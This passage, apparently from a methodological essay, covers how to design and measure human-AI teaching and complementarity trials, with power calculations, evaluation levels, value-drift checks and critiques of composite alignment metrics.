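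Splitting the results this way doesn't always reveal deference. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 difficult items, of which the AI model had answered 46 correctly. One form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on those 46 items. On the 76 it had answered incorrectly, widespread copying of its answers would have lowered people's accuracy, but accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

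Researchers can include items where the machine is wrong only if they have another way to know the right answer. In medicine, they can use what later happened to patients. In chess, they can use a stronger engine, or test a weaker program whose mistakes are easier to find. Planting a known fault in a system, as in the study with the simulated AI, works in almost any field. Where none of these is possible, the trial can show that people can predict the machine's answers, but not that they know when to trust it.

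Counting how often people follow advice isn't a substitute for measuring alignment. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT on a quiz. In 65, students followed correct guidance and answered correctly, but in 66 they followed correct guidance and still answered incorrectly. In another 46, they ignored correct suggestions and answered incorrectly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that researchers have paid less attention to people ignoring good advice than to over-reliance.

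### How many people a trial needs

The grandmasters solved 46% of their puzzles after the lessons. Suppose players who study the concept would reach the same score in a larger trial, while those who study random positions would reach 33%. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. If every answer were independent, each group would need

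$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.46(1-0.46)+0.33(1-0.33)]}{(0.46-0.33)^2} \approx 218 \text{ answers}$$

With 12 puzzles per player, that would be 19 players. But one player's answers aren't independent, because a strong player tends to do well on all of them. If the correlation $\rho$ between two answers from the same player is 0.1, and each solves $m = 12$ puzzles, the number of players needed per group is

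$$\frac{n\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}{m} = \frac{218 \times 2.1}{12} \approx 39$$

With a correlation of 0.3, it would be 79. A delayed test requires recruiting more players, because some drop out. In a study of psychology misconceptions that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed, 311 of 375 participants completed every test over two months. At that rate, the researchers would need to recruit about 47 players per group to finish with 39. They would also need puzzles on many concepts, since answers about the same concept tend to be alike too.

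Treating related answers as independent can change a study's conclusion. The classroom experiment had 2,848 observations but only 44 classrooms, and the researchers assigned each classroom as a whole to one kind of teaching. Students who practised with an ordinary GPT chatbot scored 5.4 points lower on the exam than the control group, an apparently significant difference ($p = 0.02$). When Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues used methods suited to a small number of unequal groups, the estimate stayed the same but $p$ rose to 0.11, making the evidence for harm much weaker.

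### When only a few experts can take part

A trial with four grandmasters in each group would have only about a 15% chance of detecting the difference between 46% and 33%. For an 80% chance, the lessons would have to raise scores to about 71%. A significant result would require a measured gap of at least 28 points, more than twice the real one, so small trials that find a significant effect are likely to overestimate it.

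Giving each grandmaster more puzzles reduces the number of players needed per group, but only towards a limit of $n\rho$ as $m$ grows. With a correlation of 0.1, each group needs at least 22 players, however many puzzles each player gets.

A better design would give each player well-chosen positions for some concepts and random positions for others, with the assignment of concepts varying between players. The researchers could then compare each player's results across the two conditions, which removes differences in general strength. If everyone benefited about equally, each condition would need $218 \times 0.9 \approx 196$ answers. Seventeen players could provide these by solving 12 puzzles in each condition, or four players by solving 49. A result from four players would still be weak evidence about other grandmasters. Studying one concept might also help with another.

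Researchers could also use separate groups to test whether a concept is teachable and whether it is new to the best players. They could teach it to several dozen strong players below grandmaster level and have a few grandmasters attempt the puzzles before any lessons. This wouldn't work for a concept that only grandmasters can follow.

### Three levels of evaluation

Full trials are expensive, and Doshi-Velez and Kim describe cheaper alternatives. Their three levels differ in who takes part and how realistic the task is:

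- **Application-grounded:** experts do the real task, or part of it. Doctors might use a system's explanations while diagnosing patients.
- **Human-grounded:** people, often without special training, do a simplified task that keeps the essential part of the real one. They might predict a model's output or choose the better of two explanations.
- **Functionally-grounded:** nobody takes part. Researchers score the explanation on a formal measure that stands in for how understandable it is, such as how few features it uses.

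Doshi-Velez and Kim consider formal measures most appropriate once human experiments have validated the type of model. A short rule isn't necessarily clear. A rule that uses only "neuron 1383" has a single feature, but a doctor would learn nothing from it. The teachability filter in the AlphaZero study was also functionally grounded, because the students were networks.

A conversation is harder to evaluate than an ordinary explanation, which is fixed, so researchers can score it or show it to a hundred people. In a conversation, the model's next explanation depends on the learner's last reply, so each person gets a different lesson. Kim and colleagues call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop". It makes it hard to repeat experiments or identify which part of a conversation helped. It also rules out most functionally-grounded evaluation, since there is no lesson to score until someone has taken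 part.

Random assignment still works. Researchers could assign people to a conversation or a fixed lesson of the same length, then give everyone the same test. They would be comparing two ways of teaching, so the conversations wouldn't need to be identical. The model shouldn't see the test questions, or it could teach people the answers. To find out whether adapting to the learner matters, researchers could give each transcript to a second person at the same level. If the readers learned as much as the people who had the conversations, the benefit probably came from the content. If they learned less, the benefit might have come from the adaptation or from taking an active part.

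Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for human learners while developing a method. A simulated learner can go through a thousand versions of the same lesson. But it may already know a concept that people lack, especially if its training was similar to the teacher's. It may also understand words differently from people, as Gemini did with "lack". It doesn't get tired or lose interest. It also won't forget the lesson over two months, or defer to a confident teacher as a nurse might, unless researchers add these effects.

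A model that stands in for human learners is therefore more useful for choosing which lessons to try on people than for showing that those lessons work. Before using it to choose, researchers should check that the lessons that help the model more also help people more. They could give the same 20 lessons to both and compare the improvements. If different lessons help the model and people most, optimising for the model will produce worse teaching.

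### Testing people and machines together

Joint performance should be compared with how well the person and the system each do alone. Suppose a nurse identifies 80% of urgent cases alone, the system identifies 90%, and together they identify 88%. The system has helped the nurse, but the pair still does slightly worse than the system by itself. They complement each other only if they do better together than either does alone.

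A hospital may still want the nurse involved to catch serious mistakes, so a trial should directly measure how often the nurse catches them. It also has to count false alarms. If 50 of the system's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a nurse who rejects all 1,000 will catch every mistake but also reject 950 good recommendations.

The trial must also check whether the teaching has changed people's considered values, meaning the priorities they hold after hearing the arguments and having time to think. Ordinary use of AI can change people's standards. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) discusses "criteria drift", in which users change how they judge a model's outputs as they see more of them. Such changes may be improvements, so finding one doesn't by itself show that something went wrong.

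Researchers can separate changes in values from changes in beliefs by asking questions that state all the relevant facts. Before and after the course, they could ask nurses which of two patients should get the only free bed. One has a 30% chance of dying within a month and is comfortable. The other has a 20% chance and is in severe pain. A lesson about new warning signs shouldn't affect this choice, because the question already gives the risks. If nurses who took the course become more likely to choose the first patient and a control group doesn't, the course has probably changed their priorities. The researchers could then tell them about the shift, present the arguments for both choices, and ask again a few weeks later. Nurses who keep their new answer have at least had a chance to reject it, though this can't show which answer is right.

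### How single scores mislead

Developers who optimise for any one of these measures can raise it without improving what it is supposed to measure:

| Score | How it can rise without real progress | A test that would reveal this |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to human representations | The machine loses information that people lack | Tasks where the machine used to outperform people |
| Accuracy on ordinary cases | The machine relies on a shortcut | Cases where the shortcut and the concept disagree |
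| People's predictions of the machine | The machine becomes cruder, for example by always answering "wolf" | The machine's own accuracy |
| Agreement with the machine | People defer to it | Cases where the machine is wrong |
| Joint accuracy | People pass on the machine's answers | Comparison with the machine alone, and an unaided test |
| Self-rated understanding | Explanations become more reassuring | Predictions on new cases |

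A gain in one direction can also hide a loss in the other. Suppose a hospital system gives early warning of 60 out of 100 collapses and the nurses spot 50, including 30 that the system also catches, for a combined total of 80. After a course on the system's concepts, the nurses spot 60, but the system also catches 55 of these, so the combined total falls to 65. The nurses are more accurate and agree with the system more often, but they have stopped noticing some signs that only they knew, and 15 more patients collapse without warning.

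Changing the machine can cause the same kind of loss. For example, a concept bottleneck can keep a model from using a sign of disease that no doctor has named.

### Joint metrics

Recent proposals for measuring both directions at once don't fully solve this problem. Li and Song (2025), in *Co-Alignment*, propose a Bidirectional Alignment Score, which is the plain average of five parts:

- how well each side predicts the other
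- how strongly performance responds to small changes in the code they use to communicate
- how compatible their internal representations are
- how safely and successfully they handle unfamiliar conditions
- how few steps and messages they need

An average can hide a serious failure. A human-machine pair that scores 0.6 on all five parts has an average of 0.6. If its predictability and compatibility scores rise to 0.9 while its safety score falls to 0.3, the average rises to 0.66. A person who always agrees with the machine also scores well on predictability, because they are easy to predict. None of the five parts tests what the person can do alone.

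Li and Song also propose a complementarity metric, which combines how different the two sides are with how well they work together. This is closer to what a trial needs, because it compares the team with its better member. But the score also rises somewhat when agreement increases, and a large difference between the two sides can offset poor teamwork.

Li and Song tested these metrics on a game in which one player sees a whole maze and guides another who sees only the nearby squares. When both sides adapted, the pair succeeded in 85.5% of games, compared with 70.3% when only the AI did. However, they acknowledge that the human player was simulated. In their tests of variants of the method, the best success rate was only 15.6%, and this discrepancy needs explaining before anyone relies on the 85.5% figure. Their training method also limits how far the simulated person can move from its starting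 behaviour. With real people, a limit like this might reduce manipulation, but it would restrict useful learning just as much, because it applies to any large change, whether good or bad.

The bidirectional score that Kostousov and colleagues used for brains and networks handles imbalance better than a plain average, but a network can still raise it by losing information.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues propose recording a plus, a minus or a zero for each aspect of a person that might change, such as skill, bias or reliance, rather than combining them into a single total. Each change is measured against a comparison group at a stated time. A zero requires evidence that any difference is too small to matter, so failing to find a difference isn't enough. For example, the interval for the GPT tutor's effect on exam scores runs from −4.2 to 3.3 points. This effect would count as zero if researchers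 had decided in advance to ignore differences below 5 points, but not if they had set the threshold at 2 points.

This record covers only the human side. Researchers could add the machine's accuracy on unusual cases, the effect of interventions on its concepts, joint performance and error detection. They could also set a minimum for each entry before the trial, so that a large gain in agreement couldn't make up for a nurse losing the ability to notice when the system is wrong.
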